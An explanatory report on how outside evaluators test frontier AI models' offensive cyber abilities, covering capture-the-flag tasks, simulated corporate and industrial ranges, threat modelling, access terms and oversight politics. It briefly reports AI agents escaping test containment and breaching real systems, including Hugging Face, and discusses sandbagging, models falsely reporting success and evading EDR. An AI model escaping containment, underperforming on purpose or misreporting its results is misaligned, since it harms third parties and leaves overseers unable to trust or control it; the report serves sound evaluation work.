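# Third-party stress testing of frontier AI models against cyberattack and antivirus-evasion scenarios

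## What outside cyber testing of AI models is, and who does it

In outside cyber testing, an organisation other than an AI model's developer measures how well the model can attack computer systems. The tests cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The tester, called a third-party evaluator, may be a company or a government institute. It gives the model tools and a goal, such as copying a protected file from a simulated company network, and records how far the model gets. In some tests the network also runs defensive software, and the model has to reach the goal without triggering it.

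The ability to find weaknesses in software helps both defenders and attackers, so developers want to know how good a model is at it before they decide whether to release the model. Several developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have promised stronger protections, and they use test results as part of the evidence on whether a model has reached one. Uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it, matters most for public safety. Most cyber tests measure only what the model can do by itself in an artificial setting.

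### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out which of the target's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works for the target. The attacker then gains first access, also called a foothold, by logging in to one account or getting one machine to run commands. This might involve a stolen password, deceiving an employee or a flaw in the software. Such a flaw is called a vulnerability, and a working method of using it is an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about.

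The first account seldom has the rights the attacker needs, so the attacker looks for higher privileges, usually an administrator's. The first machine seldom holds the valuable data, so the attacker usually has to move to others. This lateral movement is the long middle stage of most intrusions, and it takes as much judgement as technique. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the company's test suite, lists the decisions involved: which passwords open which machines, when to move on and when to dig deeper, and how to avoid alerting the defenders. Finally, the attacker copies data out, locks it up for ransom or interferes with whatever the machines control.

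In practice the stages repeat, because an attacker who reaches a new part of the network has to start reconnaissance again from there. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a research project that builds simulated networks for testing AI, treats discovery from outside and reconnaissance from inside as separate abilities. The linked steps from first access to the final goal form an attack chain. On The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that the British government uses for tests, the chain has 32 steps across about 20 machines. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. An attacker with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and no second tries, would finish only about 19% of the time (0.95 to the 32nd power). Real attackers can try again, so noticing mistakes and recovering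 from them matters a great deal.

How much of an attack a model carries out without help is a separate question from whether the attack works. In GTG-1002, a real intrusion campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers used a frontier model to do reconnaissance, write exploits, plan movement between machines and handle the stolen data. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, people still chose the targets, made the main decisions and checked the model's output, which sometimes described vulnerabilities that did not exist.

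### What antivirus software and EDR watch for

Antivirus software compares the files and programs on a computer with known malware, looks for suspicious features or behaviour, and blocks what it recognises as malicious. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) keeps a broader record of activity, including which program started another, which account logged in and from where, and which machines exchanged data. It raises an alert when the pattern looks suspicious and lets a defender respond, for instance by cutting a machine off from the network. A login with a stolen password may involve no malicious file, in which case the defender depends on the activity record.

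Evasion means reaching an objective without being blocked or reported by antivirus software. Operational security is the wider skill of staying unnoticed throughout an operation. A model could produce a file that antivirus software ignores, then probe every machine on the network so noisily that any defender would notice. Testing only the file would not reveal this failure of operational security.

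### What the model does in a test

A language model by itself only produces text. It needs a scaffold, also called a harness, to attack anything. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which acts over many steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of British government testing, says scaffolds let models use tools or split a task into parts.

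The simplest agent test is a capture-the-flag task, a format from hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a string of characters, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable server, and the agent has to find it. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the usual set-up as a few containers, which are isolated environments that behave like small separate computers. One holds the agent, another holds the target, and a network connects them.

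Suppose the target is a small website. The prompt gives the model the server's address, says that a flag is hidden there, and explains how to submit an answer. The model replies with a command to list the server's services. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, which shows a website, so the model requests its pages. One page handles visitors' input unsafely. The model tries to exploit this, gets an error message, diagnoses the problem and tries again. This time the server returns a file that visitors should not be able to read, and the flag is in it. The model submits the flag, a short program compares it with the right answer, and the run counts as a success.

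Failed runs usually end when the model gives up or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one run. (A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word.) Budgets vary widely. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens a run in one of its 2025 experiments with capture-the-flag and similar tasks, while the standard limit for The Last Ones is 100 million. A model's performance also varies from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task, often ten times.

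Matching a string makes grading quick and hard to dispute, but it doesn't capture partial progress. An agent that finds the flaw but runs out of budget one step short scores the same as one that never got started. The remedies Ghanem describes are to divide the task into checkpoints and to read the log of the run to see where the agent got stuck. For longer attacks, evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated network of machines and services, where they can also check whether the agent achieved a real effect, such as getting data out of the network.

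A low score does not always mean low ability. Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get the model to show everything it can do, mostly by improving the scaffold and instructions and by allowing enough tokens. Sandbagging is when a model performs below its ability in a test. Released models also carry safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that developers apply to prevent misuse. Evaluators often have these switched off. UK AISI and CAISI did so for the American models in their comparison because refusals would have hidden how capable the models were. Scores obtained this way measure the model's ability, but a member of the public using the released version may get much less help.

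### The evaluators

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a private company that builds cyber tests and runs them on frontier models. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government. OpenAI cited Irregular's tests in the published safety documents for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real computer systems during Irregular's tests. This was a serious failure of containment, the measures that keep a tested model from affecting anything outside the test.

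The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, in chemistry and biology as well as cyber security. It runs automated tests, has experts work alongside a model on a hard task to see what help the model needs to finish it, and studies how much a model helps human users. Its work overlaps with that of the companies; for example, it studied the effect of token budgets jointly with Irregular.

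Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give it access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, and all of the agreements were voluntary. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. The British and American institutes also test together. They published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within a week of its release on 16 July 2026.

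Building a range takes different expertise from testing a model, and evaluators sometimes hire outside specialists to do it. SpecterOps, a security company that carries out authorised attacks on clients' networks, builds simulated networks based on attack routes from that work. Its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, describes the ranges as neutral and trusted. The page also includes an acknowledgement from AISI, which credits SpecterOps with designing and building ranges that were "foundational" to AISI's research on multi-step attacks.

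METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit best known for measuring an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI uses that method for its own cyber results. METR also works as an outside reviewer, reading a developer's risk assessment and commenting on whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This requires access to documents and staff more than a cyber range.

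Developers also run their own tests, with the advantage that they can test a model during training and as often as they like. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra, based on internal evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is a developer's judgement of its own product under its own rules. Irregular and AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra separately and published their own accounts.

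The line between inside and outside testing is not always clear. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, a paper from Irregular, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as using Irregular's test suite to assess their models, so a developer's own results may include a test that an outsider wrote. To judge a claim of external testing, a reader needs to know who designed the test, who ran it, who paid for it, who decided what to publish and what access the evaluator had.

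### From quiz questions to real systems

The earliest cyber tests were question sets, many of them multiple-choice, which measured what a model knew but showed little about what it could do. AISI moved quickly from these to capture-the-flag tasks. Hundreds of competitors had already tried the public tasks, which provided a useful human baseline, but competitors also post their solutions online, and these may end up in a model's training data. The tasks were also mostly confined to Linux servers on simple, unmonitored networks. On Cybench, a widely used public set, the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Irregular had meanwhile written its own tasks, each testing a single skill such as analysing an unfamiliar network protocol, and kept them unpublished so that models could not have memorised the answers. Success rates on the hard ones stayed near zero until mid-2025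 and then rose to about 60% within months. Making skill tasks harder would not have fixed their other weakness, which is that a model can do well on every step separately and still fail when it has to put the steps in order and recover from its own errors.

Evaluators responded with whole scenarios, in which the agent has to carry out an attack in many stages. These remained difficult for only a little longer. No model had solved any part of Irregular's scenario suite when the company introduced it, but GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded at least once on nine of ten scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, and several other models have done so since. That range also has a planted path, a route to success built in by its designers, so completing it shows that a model can find a way through a network known to have one. The newest tests use an open path,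 with a fixed goal and no route supplied or planted. AISI's Zero Energy does this in a simulated network with stronger security controls, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* does it with real phones, databases and other products, where a solution may require discovering an unknown vulnerability. That suite still leaves room for improvement, since GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in its hardest band. The older formats remain in use because they are cheap to repeat and isolate particular skills well. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on single-skill tasks, scenarios and real systems side by side, and found it barely better than the previous model at evasion, one of the single skills.

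## Deciding what to test and on what terms

Results differ so much between kinds of test that there is no single answer to how good a model is at hacking. Whoever commissions a test first has to decide which attack they are worried about. They also have to agree with the developer on which version of the model the evaluator gets, for how long, and who decides what to publish.

### From a worry to a testable claim

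Threat modelling means working out who might attack, what they would attack and how. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides a scenario into an actor, a target and a vector, which is the sequence of events through which the actor does harm. Analysts infer the strength of the defences from the target, and the attacker's intent from the actor and vector. They pair actors with targets before adding vectors, which removes implausible combinations early. For example, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) assumes that the least capable attackers will usually avoid well-guarded targets.

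A test needs more detail than this. The evaluator has to know what the attacker already has, and needs a goal that someone can check. At least one possible result should also change a decision. If the developer would release the model whatever the score, the test may be good research but it can't inform the release. Sometimes a capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "critical" level, defines that result. Otherwise the commissioner and developer should agree on it before the first run, while neither knows which interpretation of the numbers would suit them.

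### Novices, experts and state teams

The choice of attacker affects the design more than anything else. Irregular distinguishes four types of attacker in a working draft about its scenario suite. The first three columns below follow the draft's descriptions, and the last gives a test that would suit each type.

| Attacker | Skill | Use of the model | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Minimal knowledge of the field | Hands over planning, malicious code and troubleshooting | Beginners attempt an attack with and without the model; compare how many succeed |
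| Junior practitioner | Moderate experience | Fills gaps in expertise and automates steps | The same comparison, on tasks slightly beyond the participants' ability |
| Expert | High proficiency | Builds tools, automates work and does reconnaissance | Experts work with and without the model; compare hours per target |
| State team | Specialised and well resourced | Builds the model into its own systems | The model attacks many hard targets unattended; count successes and cost |

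An expert who already completes nine attacks in ten can't improve much on that success rate, but with a model's help might do in a day what used to take a week. A beginner who can complete an attack only with the model's help is a new attacker, and that matters more for public safety than how fast the beginner works.

Measuring uplift to beginners requires human participants. Suppose an evaluator recruits 40 beginners and gives half of them the model. Seven of the 20 with the model succeed, compared with one of the 20 without it. The estimated uplift is 30 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 53 points. Narrowing it would take many more participants and a lot of supervised time. Tests of autonomy need no participants, so evaluators can repeat them overnight, which helps explain why most cyber tests measure autonomy.

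Irregular designed its scenario suite with low-skilled attackers in mind, even though the model works alone or nearly alone. It reasons that a model able to run a whole attack could also guide a beginner through one. That is plausible when the model succeeds, because the beginner has little left to do except ask. A failed run can understate the uplift a beginner would get, since a person might have noticed that the model was going in circles and restarted it. An autonomous score can also overstate uplift, because a beginner has neither the evaluator's scaffold nor a version of the model with its safeguards off.

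### One claim, worked through

Suppose a developer's board worries that a new model "could help criminals break into companies". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) offers six attributes for defining the attacker: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. In this example, the attacker is one person with no security training, a laptop and a rented server, who will spend up to $1,000 on the model over a week. The target is a company with 50 computers, which runs commercial EDR but has nobody watching the alerts at night. The attacker starts with one employee's stolen password, so the test does not cover how the attacker first gets in. The goal is to copy the customer database to a machine outside the network.

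The word "help" is still ambiguous. If the board wants to know whether this person would do better with the model than with a search engine, the evaluator needs beginners and a comparison group. If it wants to know whether the model could do the rest after the person types one instruction, the evaluator can run the model alone. In the second case, the claim to test is that the model, given one ordinary account on this network, $1,000 of model use and no human help after the first instruction, copies the customer records out in at least three of ten runs. If it does, the developer will offer the model only to vetted customers.

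The threshold of three successes in ten runs needs checking too. A model with a true success rate of 10% would reach it by luck about 7% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 50% would miss it about 5% of the time, so the rule separates those two well. But a model with a true rate of 30% would miss it 38% of the time, so a board that considers 30% dangerous needs more runs or a lower threshold. The board might also worry about an attacker who has no password, or a company whose defenders do answer alerts at night. Those are separate claims, and the board has to decide which are worth paying to test before anyone builds a network.

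### Choosing the skills and steps to measure

For tests of single skills, evaluators need a list of the skills that matter. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* sorts them into five groups:

- Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance, both from outside the target and from inside it.
- Development of malware and other attack tools.
- Use of existing tools, including ones already on the target's machines.
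- Operational security.
- "Infection vectors", meaning ways of getting in, such as exploiting a vulnerability or deceiving an employee.

To maintain operational security, an attacker has to avoid discovery during the operation, adapt to what the particular target monitors, and limit what investigators can learn if they discover the intrusion. A test that only counts alerts is a good measure of whether the attacker avoids discovery, but it doesn't measure how much investigators could learn afterward.

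Irregular separates a capability from a domain, the setting in which an attacker uses it. Finding vulnerabilities in a website, for example, differs from finding them in a phone or an industrial control system. Evaluators therefore have to choose which combinations of capability and domain to test, and few can afford to test many of them. Irregular deliberately left planning and orchestration out of its list of capabilities because many other fields also need them, but it still monitors them and finds that they often limit what models can do.

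A list of skills doesn't show which ones matter most. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), all from Google DeepMind, proposed judging this by the resources each step of an attack requires. They argued that a few resource-intensive steps have limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take experts months. On this view, the main danger is a model that greatly reduces the resources needed for such steps. If an attack takes 100 hours, including 60 to find a vulnerability and 5 to copy the data, a model that copied the data instantly would save 5 hours, while one that halved the search time would save 30.

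To find the expensive steps, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They looked for bottlenecks in these chains using incident records from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, and experts' estimates of what each phase had cost in past attacks. The next step was to design tests that would measure how far a model reduces the time or skill an attacker needs at each bottleneck, and how easily the attacker could repeat that step against many targets.

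Rodriguez and colleagues tried this approach on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 unpublished challenges from Irregular. The model solved 11, with a limit of 30 commands per challenge. Its success rate was 40% on operational security and about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that evaluators had concentrated on exploitation and often overlooked reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system over time).

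Those scores describe a model that is long out of date. Even then, the 40% was weak evidence that the model was especially good at hiding, because the researchers suggested that those challenges may have depended less on long sequences of exact commands. The neglected skills are still worth testing, since attackers need them regardless of how one early model scored. The choice of attack chains is more open to question. One main source was the use of Gemini by hacking groups that Google already tracked, so the choice probably reflects little of what beginners and users of other companies' models do. The results were also solve rates, and estimating an attacker's savings from them still took judgement.

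### The terms of access

An evaluator can only test what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the terms of an evaluation into access to the model, information about it and time.

With black-box access, the usual kind, the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internal workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access exposes all of the internal workings and lets the evaluator retrain the model. Black-box access is useful for much of a cyber test, because the evaluator can see the agent's commands and their effects. It is less useful for finding out whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

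Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varying the auditor's access to the model's internals, number of queries and computing power. For measuring how differently a model treated two groups of people, queries and computing power mattered more than access. Access mattered more for catching a developer that falsified the model's answers, and for detecting lies by language models. In lie detection, most of the gain came from seeing one of the model's internal layers. None of the tasks involved hacking, but sandbagging is closer to lying than to unequal treatment, so an evaluator who suspects it has reason to ask for access to some internals before asking for more runs.

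The agreement should name the exact version of the model, since the developer may keep training it after the test. Charnock and colleagues also recommend continued access to that version after newer ones replace it, so others can repeat the tests. Information about the developer's own tests helps an evaluator find gaps in them and check the company's safety claims.

Outside evaluators get anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days to test a model before release. AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week favours existing tests. It leaves little time to build a new one for an unexpected ability, or to find out whether repeated failures came from the model or from a broken tool.

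### Why evaluators ask for safeguards to be off

A model that refuses eight times in ten and succeeds the other two times scores 20%, even though it succeeded whenever it tried. Safeguards can also change after release, and some users find ways around them. Testing a model without safeguards shows how much harm they have to prevent, and so how strong they need to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore lists "helpful-only" models, which comply with requests the released model would refuse, among the requirements for a fuller assessment.

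Model versions with safeguards switched off are dangerous because a malicious evaluator could use one to carry out a real cyberattack, as Charnock and colleagues note, and accidents are possible too. The developers had switched safeguards off for the Irregular tests in which models compromised real systems, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). To learn what the public could do with the model, an evaluator needs a second set of runs with the safeguards on, and should report the two sets separately.

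### How independent the evaluators are

A developer that pays for a test can hire someone else next time, which gives a commercial evaluator a reason to avoid embarrassing findings. Evaluators who take no fee still need access, which developers control. When one firm serves several rivals, its staff may unintentionally carry knowledge of one company's systems to another. Its mistakes can also affect all of its clients. The developers concerned attributed the Irregular incidents to a misconfiguration involving the firm, and a scoring error would spread in the same way.

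There are still good reasons to use such firms. Few people can build these tests, and a company with a private test suite can start on the first day of a five-day window. Running the same suite on rival models makes their scores comparable. Confidentiality keeps the tasks out of training data and lets developers share information they would otherwise withhold. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting leaks between rivals with measures that other industries already use, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and giving each reviewer only the information they need.

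Control of the findings is a separate question. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days in OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report. Investigating an incident is more sensitive than running a routine test, but both raise questions of scope, access, time and editing. Before the first run, a commissioner can protect a test fairly easily by securing the right to publish a summary, limiting deletions to trade secrets and details that would help attackers, and requiring that the developer's deletions be marked.

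Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees, but they answer to politicians. The American institute, CAISI, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of plans to transfer three senior officials there.

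Critics fear that the government will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the closer connection to bring the centre more prominence and money. It could use the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. For anyone outside government, the end of publication matters more than whom the centre reports to, because they cannot check unpublished results.

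### What the law requires

Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a framework that lets developers ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. It states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

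The administration met the deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) noted that in the 3 August announcement, an official gave no details of the measurements or of how the government would report results. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outside evaluators had no public standard against which to compare their own tests.

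On 29 September the heads of several AI companies signed a further voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether its internal controls work. An auditor could make that assessment without running a cyber test.

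California's SB 53 imposes duties that include reporting "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines such incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach, which began in a test, did not trigger a mandatory report.

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Companies can sign the accompanying Code of Practice to show that they comply, and signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It is no more specific than that, but Charnock and colleagues propose treating these as three rising levels. Under their proposal, black-box access with minimal information would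 be enough for a minor update, while white-box access with comprehensive information would suit a model with a large jump in ability.

Britain set up AISI without legal powers to demand access to models, so AISI's testing has depended on agreements with developers. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that companies made to the British and South Korean governments in 2024, include external evaluation.

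## Building a realistic attack scenario

Once the claim and the terms of access are settled, the evaluator needs a system for the model to attack. It has to resemble the target the commissioner is worried about and be the same for every model tested. These aims conflict because real networks differ from one another and keep changing.

### From a real incident to an attack tree

Irregular bases its scenarios on real incidents. Its staff work out what the attackers decided at each point, what limited them and what the victim's systems were like. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a similar approach in MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. The designers modelled ten of these by hand on incidents such as the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, and used an algorithm to generate the other 30. The Equifax attackers got in through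 a flaw in a web server, found passwords stored as plain text and used them to reach dozens of databases.

Incident reports cover only attacks that somebody discovered, so they probably underrepresent very careful intruders. SpecterOps bases its ranges on client work, which doesn't have this bias but shows what hired experts do, and criminals may act differently.

The next step is to turn the incident into an attack tree, a diagram of the ways to reach a goal. The goal is at the top, and below it are the things an attacker could do to achieve it. Some branches are alternatives and others are all required. Each step has preconditions, which are the things an attacker must already have before trying it. For the earlier example of the stolen password and the customer database, a small tree might look like this:

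- Goal: copy the customer records to a machine outside the network. The attacker has to do both of the following.
  - Get the records, in either of two ways:
    - Query the database. Preconditions: the database administrator's password, and control of a machine from which the database accepts logins.
    - Copy last night's backup. Precondition: an account that can read the backup server.
  - Send the records out, in either of two ways:
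    - Upload them from an office computer. Precondition: a computer that can reach both the records and the internet.
    - Pass them through the company's public web server. Precondition: an account on that server.

Two ways of getting the records and two ways of sending them out make four routes. All four are blocked at first because the employee's account can't read the database or the backup. To open a route, the designer adds something that lets the attacker gain the missing access, such as an old set-up note on the company's internal wiki that contains the administrator's password. The designer also has to check that the routes meant to stay closed are closed. If a misconfiguration lets ordinary accounts read the backup server, the model can skip most of the test.

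The tree also helps someone reading the log of a run to tell a poor choice, such as working on the web server for hours before finding any records, from an impossible one, such as trying to log in to the database from a machine that isn't allowed to connect. Irregular labels each step in its trees with the skills and conditions it requires. It then records wrong turns, dead-end plans and actions that the state of the network made impossible.

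### Tasks, paths and campaigns

Irregular's scenario suite, CyScenarioBench, has three levels: tasks, paths and campaigns. A task tests one skill, such as writing the query that extracts customer records after the attacker has logged in. A path is a sequence of steps along one branch of the tree, for example from the wiki to the database, and requires the model to plan and remember what it found earlier. A campaign is the whole attack, with several possible routes, obstacles and incomplete information.

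Comparing the three levels shows whether a model failed a campaign because it lacked a skill or because it couldn't combine the skills it had. Campaigns are the hardest to design and need their own method of rating difficulty, which Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes.

The networks contain complete websites, login pages and internal wikis, along with outdated systems and configuration mistakes. In some scenarios, the model has to pick out a password from a meeting recording. Monitoring tools react to what the attacker does. The model can also try to deceive simulated employees, whose writing style and wariness depend on their job.

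Evaluators can use simulated employees to test deception without deceiving real people, but the score then depends heavily on how gullible the designer makes them. The scenario is easy if a simulated accountant gives a password to any polite stranger, but the model can't get the password that way if the accountant always refuses. Irregular says it modelled the employees' decisions on security research about how people behave. It also accepts that no simulation fully reproduces a real company's people and defences, and that its tools for measuring how errors build up over a long run are still coarse.

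### Building the network

In a typical capture-the-flag task, every machine can see every other, so a single scan shows the model all of them. Company networks are divided by firewalls and run Windows as well as Linux. When AISI began building ranges, it considered adding firewalls to the containers it already used. Ghanem explains that it instead chose virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers running on a larger one. They gave AISI close control over how machines connected, and let it run other operating systems and install unpatched software fairly safely.

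Information the model finds in one part of the network should relate to other parts. Ghanem gives the example of a document on one machine that reveals how a different part of the network is built. Automatic range generators tend to lose these connections because they assemble interchangeable parts without an overall plan. Ghanem also wanted convincing false leads and a lot of dull reconnaissance. Real attackers have to do this dull work, but competition organisers leave it out because players wouldn't enjoy it.

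False leads in a test range can reveal problems that would not appear if every machine were vulnerable, and *AgentCyberRange* reports two such problems. Its eight networks contain 156 machines, of which 43 belong to an attack chain and 113 are decoys. Models wasted many steps on machines with no weakness to exploit, where an experienced tester would have moved on. Also, in one network, the intended route went through a company wiki that contained passwords for the source code repository. Models took over the wiki server but never searched the wiki systematically, so they missed the rest of the route.

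### Fixing the start and the goal

Every run has to begin with the same account, tools, information and budget. AISI's ranges begin with the attacker already inside the network because, according to Ghanem, there are many ways to get in and AISI was more interested in what a model could do afterwards. Starting there leaves more of the budget for the middle of the attack, but a success doesn't show whether the model could have got in.

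The information in the prompt can greatly change a model's score. *AgentCyberRange* tests models on the same networks at three settings. In the first, the model gets only an entry address. The second adds a map of the internal network, and the third adds the names of specific vulnerabilities and other hints. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 31.7% of the tasks inside the network with the least information and 46.3% with more concrete hints. A score from such a range means little unless the evaluator reports what information the model was given at the start.

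Evidence that the model reached the goal must come from the network itself, because the model's own report of success may be false. *AgentCyberRange* checks each machine for marker files. Some of these are in a folder that only an administrator can use, which distinguishes full control of a machine from an ordinary login. For the customer database, an evaluator could add one invented customer with a unique name and check whether that record arrives at the outside machine.

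The evaluator should also rebuild the network from a clean copy before every run, so that a comparison between models doesn't credit one with another's work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model used the progress a different model had made earlier on the same target.

### Proving that the task can be solved

If a test is broken, every model scores zero, just as it would if it were incapable. Someone who knows the solution should therefore carry out the whole attack on the finished network before a range with a planted path is used. AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, which introduces the institute's free software for building cyber tests, includes this check among its good practices.

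Faults are common even in tests that researchers already rely on. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) found problems such as missing files and incomplete materials in 26 of the 210 tasks in the public NYU CTF Bench.

Larger networks have more ways to fail. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) used AI agents to build ranges from programs with known vulnerabilities. The agents first attacked each program separately and recorded the access the attack required and the access it gave. This worked for 239 of 257 programs. The system then linked these programs in chains of three where each attack gave the access the next one required. For instance, an attacker who can only read files can't continue with an exploit that requires running commands. These checks cut 23,789 proposed combinations to 1,840.

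Finally, an agent that had the solutions attacked each of the 1,840 networks from start to finish. It succeeded on 1,148, or 62%, even though every chain had looked workable on paper. Some faults appear only when the parts are combined, such as a firewall that blocks a connection an exploit relies on, or a captured machine that lacks a tool the next step needs. Some of the 692 rejected networks may have been solvable, because the agent had one hour and could fail for reasons unrelated to the network. The accepted networks all have at least one working route, but they may also have easier ones that nobody intended. To find those, the evaluator needs a second tester who hasn't seen the solution.

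### The Last Ones

AISI's corporate range has four sections, and the goal is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The steps include reconnaissance, stealing login details, moving between machines and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code). The designers planted the vulnerabilities in a sequence, and the score is the number of steps the model completes.

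The range is more realistic than a capture-the-flag task because the model must sustain a plan and use what it learned on one machine when it reaches another. If an expert needs 20 hours for the whole attack, the average step takes about 38 minutes, so few steps are likely to be trivial. But the network has no defenders or security software, and the model is not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* announced plans to add active defences.

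A fixed sequence makes it easy to compare models over time. Models from 2025 and 2026 attempt the same 32 steps, so AISI can plot how far each gets for a given number of tokens. The comparison is less reliable than the single scale suggests because the range is only one network. A model that happens to be good at one early step will look better throughout, whereas such accidents mostly average out in a suite of 70 separate tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI treated its range results as weaker evidence than its results on separate tasks because it had so few ranges.

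The other reason is that the steps depend on one another. If a model gets stuck at step 11, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done steps 12 to 32. AISI also points out that evaluators can't tell from the step count whether a model lacked the technical skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. They can learn more by starting extra runs from a later milestone and giving the model everything the earlier steps would have provided.

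### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower covers a seven-step attack on industrial control, targeting operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment). Unlike in a corporate range, an attacker who has reached a factory's controllers still has to understand what they control. Ghanem describes imitating the controller hardware in such ranges so that the evaluator can check whether the model changed the industrial process.

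An attacker usually reaches industrial equipment through ordinary office systems, and the range reproduces this. This realism made the first results hard to interpret. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model got stuck in the office part of the network. AISI cautioned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it never got far enough to try. A later version completed the range. For a commissioner who cares mainly about industrial equipment, a test that begins at the controllers would measure a model's ability to attack that equipment more directly, though it would leave out the part of the attack that stopped the earlier version.

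Comparisons between models are also coarser here than on The Last Ones, because the score is out of seven rather than 32. The two scores can't be combined, because the steps differ in size and kind, so completing half of one range isn't equivalent to completing half of the other.

### FrontierCyber

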